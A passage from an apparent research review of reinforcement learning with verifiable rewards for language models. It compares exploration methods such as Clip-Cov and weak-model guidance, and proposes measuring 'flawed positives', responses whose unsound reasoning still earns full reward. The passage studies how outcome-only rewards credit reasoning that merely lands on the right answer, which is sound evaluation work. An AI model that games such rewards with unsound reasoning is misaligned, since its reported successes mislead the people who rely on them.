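None of these comparisons measured whether a remedy reduces the share of flawed positives. This omission matters most for pass@64, where one lucky response in 64 is enough to count a problem as solved. Some of the extra problems that Clip-Cov solved might not count under Wen and colleagues' requirement that the reasoning be sound. The comparisons also did not include a count of strategies like the one Yu and colleagues made.

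*Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why more exploration does not necessarily make reasoning sounder. For one in five prompts, they had Qwen2.5-7B continue a solution begun by a smaller, weaker model. Entropy early in training was higher than with plain GRPO, the only training method they used for comparison, and pass@128 was 70.7% versus 67.8%. A judge model rated most of the borrowed openings as either misleading or no real help. If the model reaches the right answer without correcting a false opening step, the solution is a flawed positive but still earns the full reward.

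The remedies could first be compared without new training, because Jin and colleagues already sampled 64 responses per problem from each trained model. A judge could check the reasoning in the responses with correct answers and compare the share of flawed positives under GRPO, clip-higher, the adaptive bonus, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. People could also read the responses to the problems that Clip-Cov solved and GRPO did not. There are at least 44 such problems in MATH500 and Minerva combined.
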